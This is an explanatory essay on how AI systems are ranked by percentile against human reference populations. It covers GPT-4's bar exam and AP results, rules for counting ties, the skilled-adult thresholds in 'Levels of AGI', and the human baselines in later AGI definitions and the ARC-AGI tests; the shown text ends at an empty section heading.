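# Choosing the Human Reference Population When AI Is Ranked by Percentile

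## How a percentile against humans is calculated

One common way to describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability is to rank it among people. A developer gives the system a test and reports its percentile, which is the share of people in a comparison group who scored lower. "Better than 90 percent of people" and "in the top 10 percent of test takers" are both claims of this kind. Some researchers also include percentiles in their definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. These claims and definitions all depend on who is in the comparison group, and researchers disagree about who should be.

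The best-known example is GPT-4's result on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that most US states use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the language model's score as 298 out of 400 and placed it at about the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) estimated that GPT-4 stood at the 62nd percentile. The percentiles differ because the same score was compared with different groups of people. The score comes close to the 90th percentile on approximate figures for people who sat the Illinois exam in February, a group that leans heavily towards people who had failed in July and were trying again (Tech Brew, 2024). The 62nd percentile is an estimate against people sitting the exam for the first time.

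### The reference population and the sample

The reference population is the group of people against whom testers rank a score. They can define it by age, school grade, medical condition or anything else that seems relevant, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Because testers can rarely test a whole population, they test a sample of it and use the sample's scores to represent everyone's.

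The sample and the reference population are easy to confuse. Suppose 200 first-year law students take a test. The sample is those 200 students, but the reference population might be all first-year law students at their university, all those in the country or, much less plausibly, all adults. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but "80th percentile" means something different. Percentiles also vary slightly between samples, even well-drawn ones, which is why Crawford, Garthwaite and Slick (2009), in *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology*, offered methods for calculating an interval around a percentile as well as a single figure.

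Sometimes there is no well-defined population behind the scores. NCME calls the resulting statistics "user norms" and gives as examples everyone tested during a certain period, or a set of people who selected themselves. February's bar candidates in Illinois fit that description pretty well, since they are simply the people who took the exam that month. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers tend to use whichever people are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, so claims of "human level" depend on the sample. They still want to compare AI with people, but without treating a small convenience sample as if it represented humanity.

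Even with a better sample, the choice of reference population depends on the question being asked about the score. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez told a legal education course that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison for GPT-4, but that anyone who wants to compare it with an actual lawyer should use the people who pass.

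### What to do about ties

Once the reference population is chosen, calculating the percentile is mostly counting the people who scored lower than the system. The only complication is how to count people who got the same score.

Say 200 people take the same test as an AI system. Of these, 150 score below it, 20 tie with it and 30 score above it. There are three rules in use, and each gives a different percentile:

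| Ties count as | Calculation | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| none | 150 / 200 | 75th |
| half | (150 + 10) / 200 | 80th |
| all | (150 + 20) / 200 | 85th |

If B of N people score below the system and T tie with it, the system's percentile is 100 × (B + kT) / N, where k is 0, 1/2 or 1 depending on the rule for counting ties. The choice of rule can change the percentile by up to 100 × T / N, the percentage of people who tie, which is ten points in this example.

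Testing specialists have not settled on one rule for counting tied scores. NCME counts only the scores below the given score, so it leaves out ties. (NCME calls this percentage a "percentile rank" and uses "percentile" for the score at that rank, but OpenAI, like most people, calls the percentage a percentile.) The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), first describes the percentile as the percent of the group with scores "no higher than" the test taker's, which would count every tie. It then says that the most common method is to count half of the ties, and that some testers count all of them or none. None of these rules is wrong, but a percentile is ambiguous unless the rule is stated.

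The rule for counting ties hardly matters on a long scale like the bar exam's, where few people get exactly the same score. It matters a lot when the scale is coarse. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take, have only five grades, so many students share each one. GPT-4 got a 5, the highest grade, in AP Biology. About 15 percent of students also get a 5, which leaves 85 percent below. OpenAI listed the result as a range, from the 85th to the 100th percentile, but its chart plots only the bottom of the range, which counts none of the tied students as below GPT-4. Counting half of them would put GPT-4 at the 92.5th percentile, and counting all of them would put it at the 100th.

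OpenAI chose the lower figure to be conservative and acknowledged that it "creates some artifacts". Under this rule, no system can rank above the 85th percentile in AP Biology, because even a flawless paper earns a 5. The earlier model GPT-3.5 got a 4, with a range from the 62nd to the 85th percentile. So "85th percentile in AP Biology" describes a 5 if none of the tied students are counted as scoring lower, and a 4 if all of them are. GPT-4 also got a 5 in Environmental Science and in Microeconomics, where the same rule puts it at the 91st and the 82nd percentile. That nine-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of students who earn a 5 in each subject.

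### Looking a score up, or testing people

The cheaper of the two ways to get human scores is to use a test that people already take and look up the system's score in a published table. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's exam results. It gave the model past papers and practice exams, hired graders to mark the formal essays, and combined the marks using approximations of each exam's own method. On the GRE, for instance, it multiplied the share of correct multiple-choice answers by 40 and added 130 to put the result on the exam's scale of 130 to 170. It then looked up each percentile in the most recent score distribution it could find.

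The score distributions for two 2022 school mathematics contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, had not yet been published, so OpenAI used two distributions from November 2021 and reported the lowest and highest percentiles they gave. For the AMC 12, the range was the 45th to the 66th percentile.

A published score table can cover far more people than any AI developer could afford to test, but those people may never have seen the questions the system answered. ETS warns that raw scores from different versions of a test are not comparable, since one version can be harder than another. Testing companies correct for this with a statistical adjustment called "equating". A developer who converts a practice paper's raw score with a calculator from a study website, as OpenAI did for the AP exams, gets that adjustment only through the calculator, if at all.

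The other way is to give people the same tasks as the system and use their scores as a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems on a range of cognitive abilities, requires a large sample of people who are given the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and tools. This method also lets the tester choose the people, whereas the people in a published table are already fixed.

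*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 555 people who had rated everyday scenarios. Each rater's score was the average distance between their ratings and the group's average rating, so a lower score was better. When GPT-4.5 had to answer in whole numbers, as the people did, it beat 553 of the 555, or 99.6 percent. When it could use decimals, it beat all 555, which the paper reported as the 100th percentile. The whole-number result is fairer because GPT-4.5 and the people answered in the same format. Different people had rated different subsets of the scenarios, so the paper also compared each person with GPT-4.5 on only the scenarios that person had seen, and the result was almost the same.

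That 100th percentile means that nobody among these 555 people did better, though a 556th person might have. Accuracy was also measured by agreement with the group's own average. That is reasonable for social norms, which are largely a matter of what people in a group think, but it would not suit arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on what people think.

### Ranking against people, or measuring against a standard

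A percentile is a norm-referenced score, which means it compares a test taker's score with other people's. National Academies Press' *Glossary* says those people should belong to a specified reference population. A criterion-referenced score instead compares what the test taker did with a fixed standard. ETS notes that the tester sets the required score in advance but not the share of people who will reach it, so it's possible that everyone passes or that nobody does.

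The bar exam produces both a percentile and a pass-or-fail result from one set of answers. Comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers instead of February's candidates lowered it from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd. Passing is criterion-referenced, which means it depends only on whether a candidate reaches a set mark. Tech Brew noted that 298 is high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam, so if GPT-4's score of 298 stands, it passed regardless of how well the human candidates did.

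One difficulty with reporting only what a system did is that fixed standards in different areas have no common unit. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which a tester can measure by how many two-digit numbers a person can remember. That number can't be compared with a level on a scale of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) to see which is the greater achievement. Ranking both against the same people puts them on a common scale. Romero and colleagues try to keep the advantages of both fixed standards and percentiles. They grade test questions using fixed descriptions of what each one demands, and then estimate what share of the world's population could answer them.

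### Order without distance

A percentile is the share of people a system beat, regardless of the margin. A runner who finishes ahead of 90 out of 100 others is at the 90th percentile whether she beat them by a second or by an hour.

Equal differences in percentile do not represent equal differences in performance. ETS points out that the difference in performance between the 90th and 95th percentiles is nearly always larger than that between the 45th and 55th, even though the second range covers twice as many people. On most tests many people score near the middle, so a small improvement there moves a test taker past many others, while the same improvement near the top moves them past few.

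If scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) of 100, moving from the 45th to the 55th percentile takes about 25 points. Moving from the 90th to the 95th takes about 36. Moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about 27, which is more than the ten-percentile move through the middle.

The same thing shows up in GPT-4's verbal results on the GRE. GPT-3.5 scored 154, at about the 63rd percentile. GPT-4 scored 165 without image input and 169 with it, at about the 96th and 99th. So the first 11 points on the exam's scale were worth 33 percentile points, and the next 4 were worth 3. A chart of percentiles would show progress almost stopping, when much of the flattening comes from running out of people to overtake. (Points on an exam's scale are not guaranteed to be equal steps in ability either, but they do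 not bunch up in this particular way.)

Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale because percentiles compress differences near the top. If p is the share of people who can answer a question, the question's level is −log(p) in some base. In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. These levels correspond to the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, so the step from level 1 to level 2 spans nine percentile points and the step from level 2 to level 3 spans only 0.9.

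Subtracting percentiles is therefore risky even within a single exam, and comparing them across exams is riskier. ETS holds that such comparisons are meaningful only when the percentiles refer to the same people taking the same test. A lower percentile in a stronger group can easily be the better performance. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE and about the 90th on the bar exam, but this doesn't show that it was better at verbal reasoning than at law, because most people who take the GRE are applying to graduate school, while most people who take the bar exam have already finished law school.

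## Comparing AI only with people who have the skill

A percentile on the bar exam already leaves out the great majority of adults, who know very little law and never take the exam. Most tasks have no such filter, so anyone ranking an AI system at translating Japanese, for example, has to decide whether to count people who don't know any Japanese.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, leave those people out. The paper, which its eight authors at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) revised as late as September 2025, sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. It has six levels of performance:

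| Level | Minimum performance | Examples among single-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
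| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill a task requires. Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, where the reference population is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This excludes only people who can't really write English, and includes those who write badly, so a Competent system has to write about as well as an ordinary fluent adult. For many other tasks, it is much less clear how much ability counts as having the skill.

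Morris and colleagues also class each system as narrow or general. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" is therefore at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier definitions of AGI. In 2023 they judged that no public system had reached it and rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI".

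Shane Legg, a co-author of *Levels of AGI*, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised one of those earlier definitions, which describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear which people are meant. Their rule about skilled adults settles that. They state the rule briefly and hardly argue for it, but the arithmetic provides a good argument for it.

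### What counting everyone does to a percentile

Suppose 1,000 adults take a test in translating Japanese into English, and 100 of them know Japanese. An AI system that outscores 50 of those 100 and all of the other 900 is at the 50th percentile of people who know Japanese, but at the 95th percentile of the whole group. A far worse system that outscores only 10 of the 100, along with the other 900, is still at the 91st percentile of the whole group.

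The same calculation works for any skill. Let q be the share of adults who have it, s the share of those skilled adults whom the system outscores, and u the share of everyone else whom it outscores. As a fraction, the system's percentile among all adults is

P = qs + (1 − q)u

This is a weighted average of the system's standing in the two groups. It always holds, provided that every adult belongs to exactly one group and that the tester uses the same test and the same rule for ties in both. If the system outscores everyone who lacks the skill, then u = 1 and the formula becomes

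P = qs + (1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − s)

The simpler version works because the only people the system hasn't beaten are the skilled adults who did at least as well, and they make up q(1 − s) of the population. In the Japanese example, q is 0.1, so P is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 when s is 0.5, and 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 when s is 0.1.

Here are the results for skills of different rarity, still assuming that the system beats everyone who lacks the skill:

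| Percentile among skilled adults | Among all adults, if half have the skill | If 1 in 10 has it | If 1 in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 10th | 55 | 91 | 99.1 |
| 50th (Competent) | 75 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 90th (Expert) | 95 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 99th (Virtuoso) | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

When one adult in ten has the skill, the entire range of ability among people who can do the task fits into the top ten percentile points. A system that does worse than all of them but better than everyone else is at the 90th percentile. If one adult in ten could translate Japanese, a system that improved from the 10th percentile of translators to the median would be much more useful to anyone who wanted a translation, but it would rise only four points in a ranking against all adults.

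Using all adults would also make the same level demand more skill for common skills than for rare ones. Rearranging the formula gives s = 1 − (1 − P)/q, the percentile among skilled adults that corresponds to percentile P among all adults. Suppose "Expert" meant the 90th percentile of all adults. For a skill that half of adults have, an Expert system would need to beat 80 percent of the people who have it. For a skill that a fifth of adults have, it would need to beat 50 percent of them. For a skill that a tenth have, it wouldn't need to beat any of them.

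I think this is a strong reason to leave unskilled people out when the question is whether a system does a job well.

Employers choose between a system and people who can do the work, not adults in general. Morris and colleagues expect "Expert AGI" to bring economic disruption and job displacement, which makes sense only if "Expert" refers to people who could hold those jobs.

The rule also makes the bottom level very wide. A system that beats 40 of the 100 Japanese speakers is below their median, so it is rated only Emerging, even though it beats 94 percent of adults.

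The rule leaves out how rare a skill is. A system at the median of people who can split a restaurant bill and a system at the median of people who can prove theorems in topology are both Competent. Testers could supply the missing information by reporting q alongside the percentile. On the logarithmic scale that Romero and colleagues use, the rarity of the skill and the system's standing among people who have it add together, because −log(q(1 − s)) = −log q − log(1 − s). In base 10, the average Japanese translator in the example gets 1 for rarity and about 0.3 for standing.

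The choice of reference population hardly matters for skills that nearly everyone has. If 95 percent of adults have a skill, a system that matches the median skilled adult is at about the 52nd percentile of all adults.

### When people without the skill beat the system

The simpler formula fails when some people who lack the skill do better than the system. On a short multiple-choice test, a few people who know no Japanese will outscore a mediocre translator by guessing. If the system beats only 80 percent of the unskilled, u is 0.8, and a system at the skilled median ranks at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, the 77th percentile rather than the 95th. In general, the simpler formula overstates the system's percentile by (1 − q)(1 − u), which is 18 points here.

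Skill also comes in degrees. If a tester counts everyone above a certain level of Japanese as skilled, people just below that level will be nearly as good as people just above it, and some will score higher on a given test. This affects weak systems more than strong ones. A system at the skilled median probably beats almost everyone below the cutoff, but a system at the skilled 10th percentile may well not, so the weaker system's 91st percentile in the example is less certain than the stronger system's 95th. If the weaker system beats only 90 percent of the unskilled, it falls to the 82nd percentile.

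Tied scores can also make a percentile depend on how the tester counts them. Suppose a system can't translate Japanese and scores zero, as do the 900 of 1,000 adults who don't know the language, while the other 100 all score above zero. The system is then at the 0th, 45th or 90th percentile of all adults, depending on whether the tester counts none, half or all of the ties as below it. Among the adults who know Japanese, it is at the 0th percentile under every rule.

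The general formula holds in all of these cases, but none of them makes the ranking against everyone more informative about translation. When q is 0.1, 90% of the weight falls on u, which measures how the system compares with people who can't do the task.

### How Morris and colleagues apply their own rule

Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own comparison with skilled adults. They rate OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as Expert, meaning at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its images are of higher quality than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well. If fewer than half of adults count as having the skill, a system can beat most people without beating anyone who has it.

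The stated reason for the rating doesn't establish it, even if nearly every adult can draw a bit and "skilled adults" are therefore almost the same group as "most people". Beating most people means beating more than half of them, and Expert requires 90 percent. The rating might still be right, since DALL-E 2 may have been better than 90 percent of competent illustrators at some kinds of picture.

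"Levels of AGI" does not rate DALL-E 2 as Virtuoso because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers or produced illegible text. These are failures against a fixed standard and have little to do with percentiles. The paper adds that DALL-E 2 may only be Competent in practice, because most users find it hard to write instructions that get the best out of it. A system's rating therefore depends on the people using it as well as the people it is ranked against.

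At the top level, the reference population changes from skilled adults to all humans. This makes no difference for most tasks. If a system outscores every skilled adult, s is 1, and P is also 1 for any value of q as long as nobody without the skill does better. Morris and colleagues justify AlphaFold's Superhuman rating by comparing it with a highly skilled group, the world's top scientists.

"Levels of AGI" does need to compare AI with all humans, not just skilled adults, for some abilities it suggests a superintelligence might have, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. No human has these skills, so a percentile among skilled adults can't be calculated, but a system that had them would still outperform 100 percent of humans.

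A bigger limitation is that Morris and colleagues didn't measure any of this. They describe their example ratings as approximations based on published descriptions and on experience of using the systems. For example, they rated the language models of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. They say unambiguous ratings would need a standardised benchmark, and they discuss what it should be like but don't propose one.

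*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several rival definitions of AGI, gives the framework only partial marks on this point because nobody can run the test yet. It also says the mapping from percentiles to levels is open. That seems unfair, since the thresholds are clearly set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, but Morris and colleagues do leave open which tasks to include and how many of them a system must pass.

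### Summaries that drop the word "skilled"

Other researchers have often repeated the thresholds without the rule. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, define the levels by the portion of people that a system outperforms: over 50 percent for Competent, over 90 for Expert and over 99 for Virtuoso. By that wording, the translator that beat 10 of the 100 Japanese speakers is Expert, because it beat 91 percent of people. By the original rule it isn't even Competent. (The summary is loose in other ways. It gives the Superhuman threshold as over 100 percent, which is impossible, and calls AlphaGo superhuman, where Morris and colleagues have it as Virtuoso.)

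*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also omits the word, even though Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both that paper and *Levels of AGI*. It describes "Competent AGI" as median human level on most cognitive tasks. But when fewer than half of adults have a skill, such as translating Japanese, the median adult doesn't have it, so an AI could match the median without having it either. Genewein and colleagues say that the choice of comparison group is beyond their scope and refer readers to the earlier paper for details, so the omission is probably shorthand and not a change of mind. Readers who see only the shorthand will still think the standard is much lower than it is.

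Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, make the opposite change. They correctly use "skilled adults" when listing the levels, but elsewhere they equate skilled adults with human experts, and they describe their own target as surpassing 90 percent of human experts in a specialised task. Most people who have a skill are not experts at it. For example, few people would call every fluent writer of English an expert writer.

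The formula gives an idea of how far apart these readings are. Suppose one adult in ten has a skill, and the best tenth of those count as experts. If the system beats everyone outside the group in question, then being better than 90 percent of that group comes to this:

| Better than 90 percent of | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|---|
| all adults | 90th | 0 |
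| skilled adults | 99th | 90th |
| experts | 99.9th | 99th |

On these assumptions, a system that beats 90 percent of experts would be a Virtuoso on Morris and colleagues' scale, while a system that beats 90 percent of adults might be worse than everyone who can do the task. A headline could describe either system as "better than 90 percent of humans".

### A standard that no single person meets

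An obvious objection to using skilled adults as the comparison for a system meant to be general is that no one person could meet the standard. Each task has its own skilled adults, so the system has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming, the median chemist at chemistry, and so on through most cognitive tasks. It seems odd to require this of a system before saying it matches human intelligence.

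A rough calculation shows how demanding this standard could be. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, each needing a skill that one adult in ten has, a randomly chosen adult has a 5 percent chance of reaching the skilled median on any one task, and on average will reach it on one task. If having one skill made a person neither more nor less likely to have another, only about one adult in two billion would reach it on 11 or more tasks. Real skills tend to go together, so the true odds would be better, but such a person would still be very rare, and most people would be rated Emerging.

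The result depends on the tasks. If the benchmark consisted of things nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation or planning a trip, the skilled adults would be nearly the same people for every task, and many people would reach the median on most tasks. Morris and colleagues lean toward such tasks at one point, when they say that a system can be ruled out as an AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do but it can't do adequately. But the benchmark they suggest is broader and includes mathematical reasoning and creativity.

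Comparing AI with the same kind of person on every task would avoid the problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad cognitive abilities, weighted equally. Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also uses a single broad sample of educated adults. Both compare AI with a kind of person who exists, but they bring back the difficulty with rare skills, since most well-educated adults don't know Japanese either.

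Morris and colleagues can reasonably reply that they rate depth and breadth separately. Depth is how well a system does a particular task, so it makes sense to compare the system with people who do that task. Breadth is how many tasks it does to that standard. Similarly, a patient choosing a hospital would want to know how its heart surgeons compare with other heart surgeons and how its eye doctors compare with other eye doctors, even though no doctor does both jobs.

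This works well for the individual ratings but less well for the label "Competent AGI", which recombines depth and breadth. Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks a system must pass to earn the label, but they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. They point out that humans are generally intelligent even though no individual performs consistently across all tasks. That is a good reason not to demand perfection from a machine. It also supports the objection, because if a person can be generally intelligent while lacking most specialised skills, it is hard to see why a machine would need most of them.

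The breadth scale also has only two levels, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, with the highest for systems that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. With more levels, a system that matched skilled adults on a third of tasks could be put in a different category from one that matched them on a handful.

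The objection applies most strongly to people who use "Competent AGI" to mean an artificial equivalent of one person. Genewein and colleagues do this when they describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human and then give Competent AGI as the more concrete version. If "Competent" keeps its original meaning, a Competent AGI would be far more widely capable than any human. They come close to saying this themselves when they remark that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The median skilled adult is a lower standard than an expert, but the same reasoning applies, because the breadth alone would put the system beyond any individual.

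Rating each task separately avoids most of these problems. Morris and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers publish each model's mixture of levels in its documentation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles for models that reach expert level on hard tasks but fail at ones most people find simple. Each rating in such a profile can compare the model with people who have that particular skill, and the ratings together don't have to represent a single person.

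## Comparing AI with people in general

Ranking a system against people who have a skill makes sense for measuring how well it does a particular job. Some researchers instead ask whether a system has the mental abilities that people generally have, and they compare it with a much broader population. Their proposals range from adults who finished school to everyone alive, including babies.

### Ten faculties and a sample of educated adults

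In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed educated adults as the comparison group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Three of the thirteen authors (Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) also worked on *Levels of AGI*, which counts only skilled adults in its percentiles. Burnell and colleagues call the older framework a first step but don't explain why they changed the comparison group.

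Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

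Testers would give the system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each. The resulting profile might put a system at the 95th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want to sample widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability. But they also want to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. The sample is a compromise between including everyone, as the first aim suggests, and leaving out people with little schooling,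 as the second does.

Google's announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* drops the education requirement and mentions only a representative sample of adults, which is a different population. Suppose 70 percent of adults finished upper secondary school, and a system outperforms half of them and all the adults who didn't finish. The system is at the 50th percentile of adults who finished and the 65th percentile of all adults. The actual share who finished varies a lot between countries, and Burnell and colleagues don't say which country's demographics the sample should represent.

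### Are faculties different from skills?

The best defence of the wider sample is that faculties are more widely shared than specialised skills. Nearly every adult can pay attention, remember things and make plans, but few adults outside Japan know Japanese. For faculties, then, it hardly matters whether testers count skilled adults or all adults. On this view, Morris, Dafoe and Legg are still applying the old rule, but to more basic tasks.

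Comparing AI with people in general works well for attention and for much of perception and memory. But Burnell and colleagues also include many learned skills in their list of faculties. Their appendix puts understanding computer code under perception and writing it under generation. Memory includes specialist knowledge of law, medicine, finance and coding. Problem solving covers "domain-specific" problems, such as designing algorithms and making scientific discoveries. Most people with a high-school diploma have never learned to program, so a system that programs badly will still outrank them.

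Languages get more careful treatment. A system needs only one language to demonstrate reading comprehension, and any others count as knowledge. Knowing Japanese as an additional language therefore doesn't affect the comprehension score, but it still counts under memory.

A single broad sample is most misleading when a test covers specialist knowledge. Suppose a test has ten questions on each of ten professions, such as law and medicine, and everyone in the sample works in one of the ten. Each person correctly answers all ten questions on their own profession and two on each of the others, for a total of 28. A system that correctly answers five questions on every profession scores 50, which beats everyone and puts it at the 100th percentile. But everyone in the sample outscores it, ten to five, on the questions about their own profession.

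The system in this example knows more than any of these people, and that might matter to somebody who wants a general assistant. Somebody who wants legal advice should care how it compares with lawyers. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this point, since they say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do. They also leave open how to combine task scores into a faculty score, so testers could report specialist knowledge separately and rank it against specialists. Testers would then use the broad sample only for the abilities it suits.

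So measuring basic faculties justifies the change of population only where the faculties really are basic. The education requirement is a sign that some aren't, because there would be little reason to exclude people without much schooling from a test of noticing sounds or ignoring distractions.

### Matching half of people at everything

A profile of ten percentiles is also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but the system may match fewer than half of the people in all ten at once.

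If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median in each would match or beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten, because each faculty halves the number of people remaining. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were below the median in every faculty. Most people would probably be better than the system in at least one faculty.

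The 99th percentile doesn't have this problem to nearly the same degree. At most 1 percent of people can beat such a system in each faculty, so at most 10 percent can beat it in any of the ten. When Burnell and colleagues say that this system can match almost anyone in the sample across the board, they are roughly right. (They add that even a good sample will probably miss some of what people can do, so anyone who gets this result should look further before drawing conclusions.)

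These calculations and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Google launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where it thought good tests were scarcest.

### A well-educated adult with no sample behind it

Another way to compare AI with people in general is to describe a type of person and work out what that person can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult. They mean abilities that well-educated people often have, not everything such people know between them. They say their definition is about human-level AI and doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

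Hendrycks and colleagues turn the description into a test by setting pass marks. A system gets full marks for writing if it earns at least 4 out of 6 on GRE essay questions. It gets full marks for arithmetic if it answers more than 95 percent of a standard set of school word problems correctly. For science, it needs a grade of 5 on the AP exams in two subjects out of physics, chemistry and biology. (All of these marks are subject to checks that the system hasn't just memorised the answers.)

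Requiring a system to pass only two of the three sciences is a sensible way to represent one person's education, because few people are strong in all three. The rules for history and social science are similar. These rules partly avoid the problem with "Competent AGI", which requires a system to match a different group of specialists on each task.

The marks add up to a score out of 100. GPT-4 got 27 percent and GPT-5 got 57 percent, which was still the newest score on the website for *A Definition of AGI* in August 2026. GPT-5's score is its share of the available points, not the percentage of well-educated adults it outperformed. It earned all 10 points for mathematics, all 10 for reading and writing, and none of the 10 for storing new long-term memories. The table of scores lists only the two models, so readers can't tell from it how many adults would do better.

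A well-educated adult might well score less than 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, and that a college degree isn't enough. Mathematics alone runs from arithmetic to calculus, which many graduates never studied or have since forgotten. A 5 on an AP exam is also a demanding standard, since they estimate that it often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among people who take the exam.

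The definition is therefore much closer to a fixed standard than to a comparison with a population. Its name suggests an ordinary educated person, but meeting its pass marks would take an unusually well-rounded one. A system could fall short of AGI on this definition and still do better than many educated adults on most of the test.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that need no language or specialist knowledge, and they compare AI with people the testers recruited. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Members of the public are a natural comparison for this ability. If a puzzle is new to everyone, nobody starts with the skill, so there is no unskilled group to exclude.

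In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to check that every task was solvable. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, notes that the winner had limited resources. The score is therefore a poor guide to what the largest models could do.

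ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" is based on this rule, so it means that each game can be solved by some people, not that any one person solved them all or that the average person can solve most of them.

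A game can count towards the 100 percent even if eight of the ten people failed it. Even harder games can get in by luck. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that two or more people in a random group of ten would solve it. But the foundation says that six or more people solved many of the games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also reports that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games in the July 2025 preview, most of them successfully, which suggests that people found the early games manageable.

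The foundation uses a different human figure to score AI. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who finished the level. When an even number of people finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

As a result, the baseline person stands higher in the original group of ten when a level is hard. If failing counts as doing worse than finishing, the baseline works out like this:

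| People who finished, out of 10 | Baseline person's place | Share of the ten who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd | 80% |
| 4 | 3rd | 70% |
| 6 | 4th | 60% |
| 10 | 6th | 40% |

The foundation recruits from the general public but measures AI against the people who could do the task. This is close to the skilled-adult rule in *Levels of AGI*, except that the foundation identifies skilled people by testing them.

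### What an AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 means

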